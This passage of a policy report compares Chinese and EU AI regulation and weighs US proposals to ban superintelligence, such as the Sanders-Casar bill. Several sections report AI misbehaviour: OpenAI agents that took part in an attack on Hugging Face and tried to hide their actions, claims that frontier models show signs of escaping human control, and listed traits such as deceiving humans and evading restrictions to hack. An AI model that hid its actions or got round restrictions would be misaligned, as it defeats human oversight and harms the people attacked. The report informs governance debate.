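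1. **Check the training data.** Staff take samples from each source and reject any source in which more than 5 per cent of the material is illegal or harmful.
2. **Test the answers.** They write at least 2,000 questions about 31 kinds of risk and try at least 1,000 of them on the chatbot. At least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable.
3. **Test the refusals.** They write 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse and 500 that it should answer. In samples of each, it must refuse at least 95 per cent of the first group and no more than 5 per cent of the second. The second group includes questions about Chinese politics and history, so the company can't pass by making the chatbot silent on those subjects.
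4. **File the results.** The company sends its assessment to the CAC's Shanghai office, which forwards it to Beijing for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*.

Tech Jacks Solutions, a firm that sells compliance advice, estimates that registering a generative AI model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) takes three to six months. A company that builds its product on an already registered model needs only local approval, which takes two or three months. By the end of June 2025, the CAC had registered 439 generative AI services, and its local offices had recorded another 233 products built on registered models, according to MLex's *China registers 439 generative AI services under interim rules, says Internet regulator* (2025).

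Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that many companies now only have to register, and Matt Sheehan, who found that officials treated registration more like licensing. The difference is small for the company in Shanghai if officials can keep asking for changes until they are satisfied. China is stricter in this respect than California, which can't stop a company from releasing a model.

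The Chinese checks mainly cover what a chatbot tells people. AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* includes an instruction to pay close attention to long-term risks, such as AI that can deceive people or copy itself. It gives exact pass marks for questions about history, but none for these risks.

### Whether China's rules slow frontier development

No Chinese rule limits how much computing power a company may use in training, how capable its models may become, or how much of its research it may hand over to AI. Registration can delay a public launch by months, but the company can train its next model in the meantime. The ethics measures apply to research as well as products, so they could in principle delay a project, but China relies mainly on institutions to review the ethics of their own work.

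American policy has probably slowed Chinese developers more than Chinese policy has. Controls on advanced chips have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Chinese developers openly discuss recursive self-improvement. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the AI company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

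The draft export controls of October 2026 don't change this. *Announcement No. 48* (2026), from China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM), proposes adding 23 AI technologies to the list of controlled exports. Companies already have to register before exporting any of them. China would ban the export of some, including AI that generates malicious code, according to Xinhua, and models trained on key sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Exporting others, such as AI that searches for flaws in software, would require a licence.

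Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps and websites. Technology already public would be exempt, and companies could get automatic licences to release new open-weight models. DeepSeek and MiniMax have already received clearance to take models abroad, according to state media reports cited in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026).

The commerce ministry says the controls will help keep AI "always under human control" and do not target any country, according to Phoenix News (2026). The controls limit who outside China may have a technology, which could keep a dangerous tool from foreign criminals. But they do not restrict what a Chinese company may build, so they do nothing about a model that escapes control in a Chinese laboratory.

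### The Qiushi essay and Beijing's moral case

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*. In it, Qing Yuan (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Qiushi republished the passage on its website eleven days later, so the editors evidently stood by it.

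Qing Yuan's essay recommends laws, monitoring and emergency plans, together with "reasonable" room for companies to experiment, but it does not ask anyone to slow down. It is an essay in a party journal, not a law, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. It is still evidence that at least some people in Beijing see the danger. On 20 November, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI. China's short account of the meeting gives little more detail.

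Beijing presents its policy as a matter of fairness between nations. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few rich countries have 87 per cent of large AI models, and warns against "new historical injustice" if poorer countries are left behind. Qing Yuan asks countries to "keep AI people-centred" and use it to help civilisations learn from one another, and accuses some, without naming them, of putting their own security above everyone else's. Unlike Vance and Trump, who ask which civilisation will lead, Qing Yuan presents AI as something all civilisations should share.

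Part of this case is strong, because most of the world's people live in countries with little say over AI. Pope Leo makes a similar complaint. But Qing Yuan also contrasts Western individual rights with a balance between personal and public interests, without saying who decides what the public interest is. In China the party decides, and the people whose chatbots must give approved answers about history can't vote it out. Qing Yuan also wants every state to be free to choose how it governs AI. That would protect small countries from American rules, but it would also give China a reason to refuse the inspections that a joint slowdown would need.

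Chinese experts have objected mainly to the terms of American slowdown proposals. Chen (2026), in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*, quotes Xin Qiang of Fudan University as saying that AI governance should not "lock in existing technological advantages". That is a fair criticism of Amodei's September essay, which would limit any slowdown to one that preserves the American lead. Ma Jihua, an industry analyst, said that the United States would not be able to hold back China's progress. These experts were speaking to a state newspaper, so their remarks are better evidence of the official position than of what Chinese scientists think in private. None of them says whether China would accept an equal agreement.

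### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024 and mostly regulates AI by its use. It forbids a few uses, such as some kinds of social scoring, and puts heavier duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, and applies to any company that offers one in the EU, including American and Chinese companies.

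Since August 2025, the European Union has required companies that release a new general-purpose AI model there to keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The first two duties don't apply to most open-weight models.

The EU presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then also:

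- test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the risks it could pose across the EU;
- protect it against theft;
- report serious incidents.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It covers weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Signers promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks are unacceptable. This promise is the closest thing Europe has to a limit on frontier development, but each company decides what level of risk is acceptable.

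Developers don't need the EU's approval before releasing a model. But since August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is more. It can also make them withdraw a model from the European market. Four months is too short to judge how strictly it will use these powers.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

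In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The European Parliament and the member states agreed on its AI provisions in May 2026. Most of the changes are delays:

| Duty | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
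| Machine-readable marks on AI content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |

The package also extends some regulatory relief for small companies to slightly larger ones. But it adds a ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

Fear of falling behind was a major reason for these delays. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, warned in a report for the Commission that Europe was losing ground in technology and that its rules were holding innovators back. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. The Trump administration was also pressing Europe to loosen its digital rules. The Commission had a practical reason too, because the technical standards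 for high-risk AI were late and companies would have had to obey the law without guidance on how to comply.

The company heads had also wanted to postpone the duties on general-purpose models, and the EU refused. Competition therefore delayed protection for job applicants and borrowers, but the EU kept its safety duties for frontier models.

### Compliance costs and investment

Critics of the AI Act often cite a 2021 estimate by the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce investment in AI by almost a fifth. The estimate drew on a study for the Commission, which had calculated that compliance would add about 17 per cent to the cost of an imaginary AI product that took €170,000 to develop.

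Researchers who had worked on that study objected to this use of it, saying the extra cost applied only to high-risk systems, perhaps 5 to 15 per cent of the total, and only to companies that were not already doing any of the required work. Both calculations were made before the EU added its duties on general-purpose models, so they are of little use for estimating the cost to frontier developers.

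The best evidence about investment comes from an older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. The economists Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after that date, and found that the number of European deals fell by about 18 per cent relative to American ones. Comparing the two places helps rule out a worldwide slump, which would have affected both. But an American boom would have produced the same result as a European decline, and the study covered only the first months, when some investors may have been waiting to see how the law worked.

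Rebecca Janssen and colleagues studied about four million apps in Google's app store and found that the GDPR drove out roughly a third of them and halved the number of new ones. These findings are a serious reason to be wary of broad rules for thousands of small companies, but they are weaker evidence about safety duties for a dozen companies with huge budgets. Those duties are too new for a similar study.

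Comparing whole countries doesn't settle whether regulation slows AI development. In 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI was $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, though the Chinese figure leaves out government money. Europe was already far behind the United States before the AI Act. China checks chatbots before launch and Europe does not, yet China is America's closest rival. Chips, capital and skilled researchers probably explain more of these differences than AI rules do.

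### American companies that use Chinese models

Even if rules don't slow American developers much, they could lose customers to Chinese competitors. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. It covers Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen in an assistant that handles about 80,000 customer interactions a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). These three examples can't show how common the practice is.

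The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares these models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which small American phone companies bought because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace such equipment. AI models may be harder to trace, because anyone can copy, modify and rename them. The committee also says that Zhipu's newest open-weight model can build complete cyberattack tools, and that removing its safeguards costs only a few thousand dollars.

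The chairs attribute the trend to cost, customisation and performance close to the frontier. They also say the United States has no open-weight alternative that is good and cheap enough, and they do not list American safety rules as a cause.

The cost of safety rules would make little difference to a company choosing between an American and a Chinese model. Suppose the company pays $1 million a year for the American model and could run the Chinese one for $300,000. If safety rules cost the American developer 0.5 per cent of its revenue, and it passed on the whole cost, the American model would cost $5,000 more. Switching would then save the company $705,000 a year instead of $700,000.

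Rules that make American models less useful or less reliable are more likely to drive customers away. Hugging Face investigated the July attack by OpenAI's agents with a Chinese open-weight model, because more tightly restricted American models had proved less useful for the job. When the administration suddenly removed Anthropic's models in June, it also gave businesses a reason to prefer a model that nobody can take away. Clear rules with exceptions for security researchers would reduce both problems.

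The risk is greatest for American open-weight models. If a law made their developers liable for everything strangers did with them, many developers would stop releasing them, and companies that wanted a model they could modify would turn to Chinese ones. Congress advanced a bill in September 2026 to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, as The Star reported in *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Legislators could also put some duties on any company that offers an AI service in the United States, whichever country its model comes from, so that Airbnb, for example, could not avoid those duties by choosing Qwen.

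The Chinese government may itself limit the trend. In July 2026, Chinese officials talked with Alibaba and other companies about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models. Trivium China, a research firm, describes the two governments as restricting the same flow of models from opposite ends.

### How far the claim about rivals is true

China regulates AI, so opponents of an American testing law are wrong to argue that it doesn't. China does not limit the speed of AI development, as opponents of such a limit point out, but the limit might still be worth having. Anyone who says that regulation is harmless has to explain what happened to European start-ups after the GDPR.

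China's registration system also shows that its government could control frontier AI if it wanted to. Officials can already keep a chatbot off the market until it gives approved answers about history, so they could also require a model to pass a test for loss of control before release. They have not done so, and delaying a release would not make a model safe inside the company that built it. The promised AI law will be better evidence of Beijing's intentions than any essay or speech. If the draft places duties on companies while they train a model or use it internally, China will have begun to regulate the part of AI development that worries Amodei most.

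## Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Neither China nor the European Union forbids companies from building superintelligence. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for such a ban in its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence, which now has 71,390 signatures. The ban would last at least until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in".

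The signers include five Nobel laureates, the two most cited scientists of all time and religious leaders, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Paolo Benanti, the priest who criticised Thiel's lectures, signed the statement. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, also signed. People this different could sign together partly because the statement doesn't mention who would enforce the ban. Bannon is a nationalist and may not want the international inspectors that other signers think the ban needs.

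Both conditions for lifting the ban are hard to apply. No existing body can declare a scientific consensus on AI safety, and scientists might never reach one without studying systems close to superintelligence, which a strict ban would prevent. "Public buy-in" could mean a poll, a vote in Congress or the agreement of many countries. In the institute's own poll, which Mowshowitz cites in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, 64 per cent agreed with the statement, so the public had not yet bought in.

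### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, chair of the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. They introduced it on 23 September. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, their aim was to "stop AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack, in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents took part and tried to hide their actions. British legislators have a similar bill, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

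According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the text of the American bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy two kinds of AI: AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks, and AI that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The sponsors' summary, Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the first kind more broadly. It includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model that was as good as a professional at law, programming and translation but poor at everything else might be legal under Stan's version and illegal under the summary's.

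The bill also outlaws "precursor" traits, defined as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence. It lists six, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) explains that nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them. They include the ability to:

- automate AI research or greatly speed it up;
- get around restrictions to hack into computers;
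- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceive humans;
- modify its own functions.

The bill would also immediately pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The pause would end once a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would have to submit their plans before development and get approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

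The rule for ending the pause would give considerable power to whoever controls appointments. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2010, but Republican senators blocked its nominees, and it had no confirmed director until 2013. That delay weakened regulation, whereas a similar delay at the new department would prolong the pause. A president who opposed the pause could shorten it by filling the posts quickly and approving lax rules. Trump, who has called the danger a hoax, would have strong reason to do so.

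Several employees of AI companies support the bill. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, as saying that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Some people who want strong regulation do not support the bill. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long criticised the AI companies and asked the Senate for an AI agency in 2023. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that a pause of several years may be necessary but rejects a "permanent, unilateral ban".

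### Casar's narrower ban

In early November Casar posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement). The day before, the evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Casar later said on a podcast that a "skinny bill" on RSI should be a priority for the new Congress and might attract Republicans.

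When asked how this ban would work, Casar pointed to the larger bill. Reason notes that the larger bill mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it. Its nearest equivalent is the precursor trait about automating AI research, which covers a model's ability even if nobody uses it. A narrower law could instead regulate what companies do, for instance by forbidding them to train a new model using changes designed by another model unless a qualified person has understood and approved those changes. AI systems could still write code or suggest experiments, and inspectors could check the company's records. The rule's weakness is that a tired engineer can approve a change without understanding it.

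### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

The three bills to regulate frontier models would not ban superintelligence outright. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but Hashim and colleagues found large differences in how they would do it:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) |
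| Who sets safety standards | No binding federal standards | The government, through its conditions for approval | The government |
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Who can block a model | The government, if the model is dangerous | The government, by refusing approval | The Commerce Secretary, if the danger is unacceptable |
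| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

The FRONTIER Act has changed the most. The July 2026 version had three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The revised bill drops that version's limits on new state laws, and Obernolte, the leading Republican, has not formally joined it. Because the revised bill has no binding standards, a company might not know in advance what would lead the government to block its model. The present system has the same fault, because the administration keeps its criteria secret.

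The MONITOR Act would at least make approval a legal requirement that everyone could read. The SAFE AI draft would go further by having government evaluators test models before a company uses them internally. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and require "meaningful human oversight" of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research, which is close to what Casar wants.

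Most of the SAFE AI draft would take effect 18 months after passage, so if Congress passed it in January 2027, the main duties would begin in July 2028. The Commerce Secretary, however, could order emergency halts almost at once.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act differs from all three in how it treats safeguards. It would outlaw a model that can hack into computers, however well the company controlled the model. The SAFE AI draft would allow the company to release the same model if it met the government's standards. The choice between them therefore depends partly on whether safeguards can ever be good enough. Supporters of a ban think nobody knows how to make them good enough for superintelligence.

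### Gambling with everyone's life

The most widely shared moral argument for a ban is about consent:

1. Superintelligence might kill everyone or take control away from them. (Factual)
2. Nobody may expose other people to so grave a danger without their permission. (Moral)
3. AI companies do not have the public's permission. (Factual)
4. Therefore nobody should build superintelligence until the public agrees.

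The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* complains that companies are pursuing superintelligence without "broad public consent". Sanders likewise objects to letting "a handful of Big Tech CEOs write their own rules", as quoted in Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026).

The moral premise must include the words "so grave", because people constantly expose strangers to small risks. Drivers in the United States kill about 7,000 pedestrians a year, or roughly one person in 50,000, and they never ask permission to impose that risk. Most people accept it because it is small, nearly everyone benefits from roads, and voters can change the traffic laws. A 1 per cent chance of human extinction would expose each person to about 500 times as much risk, and most of those people cannot vote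 in the country where the companies are based. An accelerationist who thinks the true chance is one in a million can accept the moral premise and still reject the conclusion.

It is also unclear what would count as permission. If everyone had to agree, one objector could stop superintelligence forever, however safe it became. If a majority were enough, it could still put the minority's lives at risk against their will. Democracies make other decisions about shared dangers by majority vote, such as where to build a nuclear power station. Supporters of the ban could reasonably accept the same rule here, but the vote would have to include people outside the United States.

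On this argument, a ban should end when the public has agreed to the risk. The Statement on Superintelligence includes that condition. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act doesn't say when its main prohibition would end, so Congress would have to repeal it even if scientists and the public were both satisfied. Sanders and Casar could answer that Congress is the right body to decide when the public has agreed.

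### Human work and human control

Another argument is that superintelligence would be bad for people even if it were safe. Prince Harry said AI should "serve humanity, not replace it". A speaker in the Senate collected predictions from AI industry leaders, according to the Congressional Record, published by govinfo. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI expected most white-collar work to be "fully automated" within 12 to 18 months, and Amodei thought AI would be better than humans at "essentially everything" within a few years.

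If the only loss were income, governments could tax AI companies and give everyone money. The argument therefore depends on the claim that work is valuable in itself. A famous piece of evidence is Marienthal, an Austrian village whose factory closed in 1929. Sociologists who studied it found that the unemployed had far more free time but borrowed about half as many library books as before, even after the library stopped charging them. Many seemed to lose their sense of purpose along with their jobs. But they had also become very poor, so Marienthal doesn't show what would happen to people with plenty of money in a society where nobody needed a job. Retired people often live well without a job, and people still enjoy chess although computers have beaten the best players since 1997.

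The loss of control is a stronger reason for concern. Governments have usually had to take some account of ordinary people because they needed them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines could do all of this better, a government could ignore its citizens with few consequences, and a strike would achieve nothing. A generous income would not solve the problem, because whoever paid it could stop paying. Voting rights would help only as long as the people in charge of the machines respected them.

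However, a ban on superintelligence would prevent only part of this. On Stan's reading of the bill, AI that was no better than an average office worker, but much cheaper, could legally replace millions of people. Supporters can reply that people who lose jobs to such AI can still move to work that machines do badly, while superintelligence would leave no such work. The ban is therefore a reasonable final safeguard for human work, but workers would need other laws much sooner.

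### Things that should not be made

Some people think that certain things are wrong to make, whatever the benefits. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, and not only because it is dangerous. In December 2024, 38 scientists asked their colleagues not to make "mirror" bacteria, which would be built from reversed molecules, because the bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. Some of them had hoped to create such bacteria themselves. These examples show that societies and scientists can decide not to build a possible technology.

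They don't show that a feeling that something is wrong is reliable. In the early 1970s the bioethicist Leon Kass and others objected to in vitro fertilisation, partly because they thought it degraded human reproduction. More than ten million children have since been born through it, and few people now think they shouldn't have been. A supporter of the ban can answer that a baby conceived in a laboratory threatens nobody else, but this answer relies on the danger of superintelligence rather than the claim that making it is wrong in itself.

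The claim is stronger as a separate argument if a superintelligence could have experiences and interests. Its makers would then have to choose between keeping a conscious being under permanent control, which looks like slavery, and freeing something that could overpower them. Pope Leo would reject this dilemma because he thinks machines can only be tools. Someone who is unsure whether he is right has a reason to avoid creating the dilemma.

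### Whether the bill criminalises existing AI

When introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get around restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on their list of forbidden traits. Reason concludes that, by the sponsors' account, the bill would outlaw AI that the leading companies already have.

This is right about the bill's text, and the problem extends beyond those companies. The bill also covers possession, so a hospital that ran such a model on its own computers might break the law without building anything. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, but its list of traits sets no minimum level of danger, and even a model that bluffs at poker deceives humans. The sponsors could fix this by requiring a high degree of each ability and giving current users time to comply.

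Supporters could also say that the bill is meant to outlaw some present models, since such a model caused the Hugging Face attack. That position is coherent, but it amounts to a ban on much of today's frontier AI, and they should defend it as one.

Reason also objects that the bill bans systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. The law already does this with biological weapons, which are illegal to keep even if the owner never uses them, because the first use could kill thousands. That reasoning justifies banning an AI system that could kill everyone, but not one that could tell a lie. Reason is worried, too, that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness normally means ignoring a serious risk that one knows about, so an engineer who made an honest mistake would not be guilty. But it is hard to know the risk of breaking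 a law whose central terms are so vague.

### Defining and enforcing a ban

A company usually learns what a model can do by training and testing it, so it may discover that it has broken a ban on superintelligence only after the system exists. Legislators could instead ban systems that show warning signs, which would catch the danger earlier but also prohibit many harmless systems. The breadth that Reason criticises is partly a result of acting early. A limit on computing power avoids the problem of late discovery, because a company knows before training how many operations it will use, but legislators would have to lower the limit as methods improve.

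Inside Telecom's *Banning Superintelligent AI Is a Terrible Idea* reports the objection that superintelligence is a form of knowledge, so a government can no more outlaw it than outlaw mathematics. The same argument would apply to nuclear weapons, since their physics is also knowledge, yet governments control them mainly by controlling uranium. The equivalent for AI is advanced chips, which only a few companies make.

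The article also calls a ban "unilateral disarmament", and some people in the industry told Casar that they opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The bill directs the new department to work with the State Department to seek such an agreement. But the pause would begin before any other country had agreed, and a halt by one country would only delay superintelligence.

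### Cures, and the power to enforce a ban

Casar says he is excited about AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs", and the Future of Life Institute wants AI tools to help solve the world's most pressing problems. Much medical AI would fall outside the bill's pause. AlphaFold, for example, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won its makers a Nobel prize, needed less than a thousandth of 10^25 operations.

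The bill's precursor traits are a greater threat to AI that designs medicines. In 2022 researchers at an American drug company took a model they used to avoid poisonous molecules and told it to look for them instead. Within six hours it had suggested 40,000, including the nerve agent VX. A tool for designing medicines can often help to design chemical weapons, so the bill as written might outlaw it.

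Some cures may also require superintelligence itself. Delay leads to deaths, as Andreessen argues, and a ban stops others from preventing them. If a stranger throws a rope to a drowning man and a policeman takes it away, the policeman is partly responsible for the death. Supporters of the ban would reply that this rope might drag everyone on the shore into the water. If that danger is large enough, they are right to prohibit superintelligence, but they owe patients a way to find out when the danger has passed. The Statement's conditions offer a way, though a vague one.

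An effective ban would eventually have to cover the whole world, which raises Thiel's fear of world government. Two treaties suggest how much power enforcing a ban would require. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an organisation of about 500 people that inspects military sites and civilian factories. By 2023 the organisation had overseen the destruction of every stockpile its members had declared, without becoming anything like a world government. But Syria joined in 2013 and went on using chemical weapons.

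Supporters of the ban believe that a single hidden superintelligence could kill everyone, whereas a hidden stock of nerve gas can kill thousands of people. The ban's inspectors would therefore have to catch nearly every cheat, which would require much more intrusive powers than chemical weapons inspectors have. A renewable expiry date would limit the danger from those powers. It would fit better with the Statement, which already expects that the ban might end, than with the permanent prohibition that Sanders and Casar propose.
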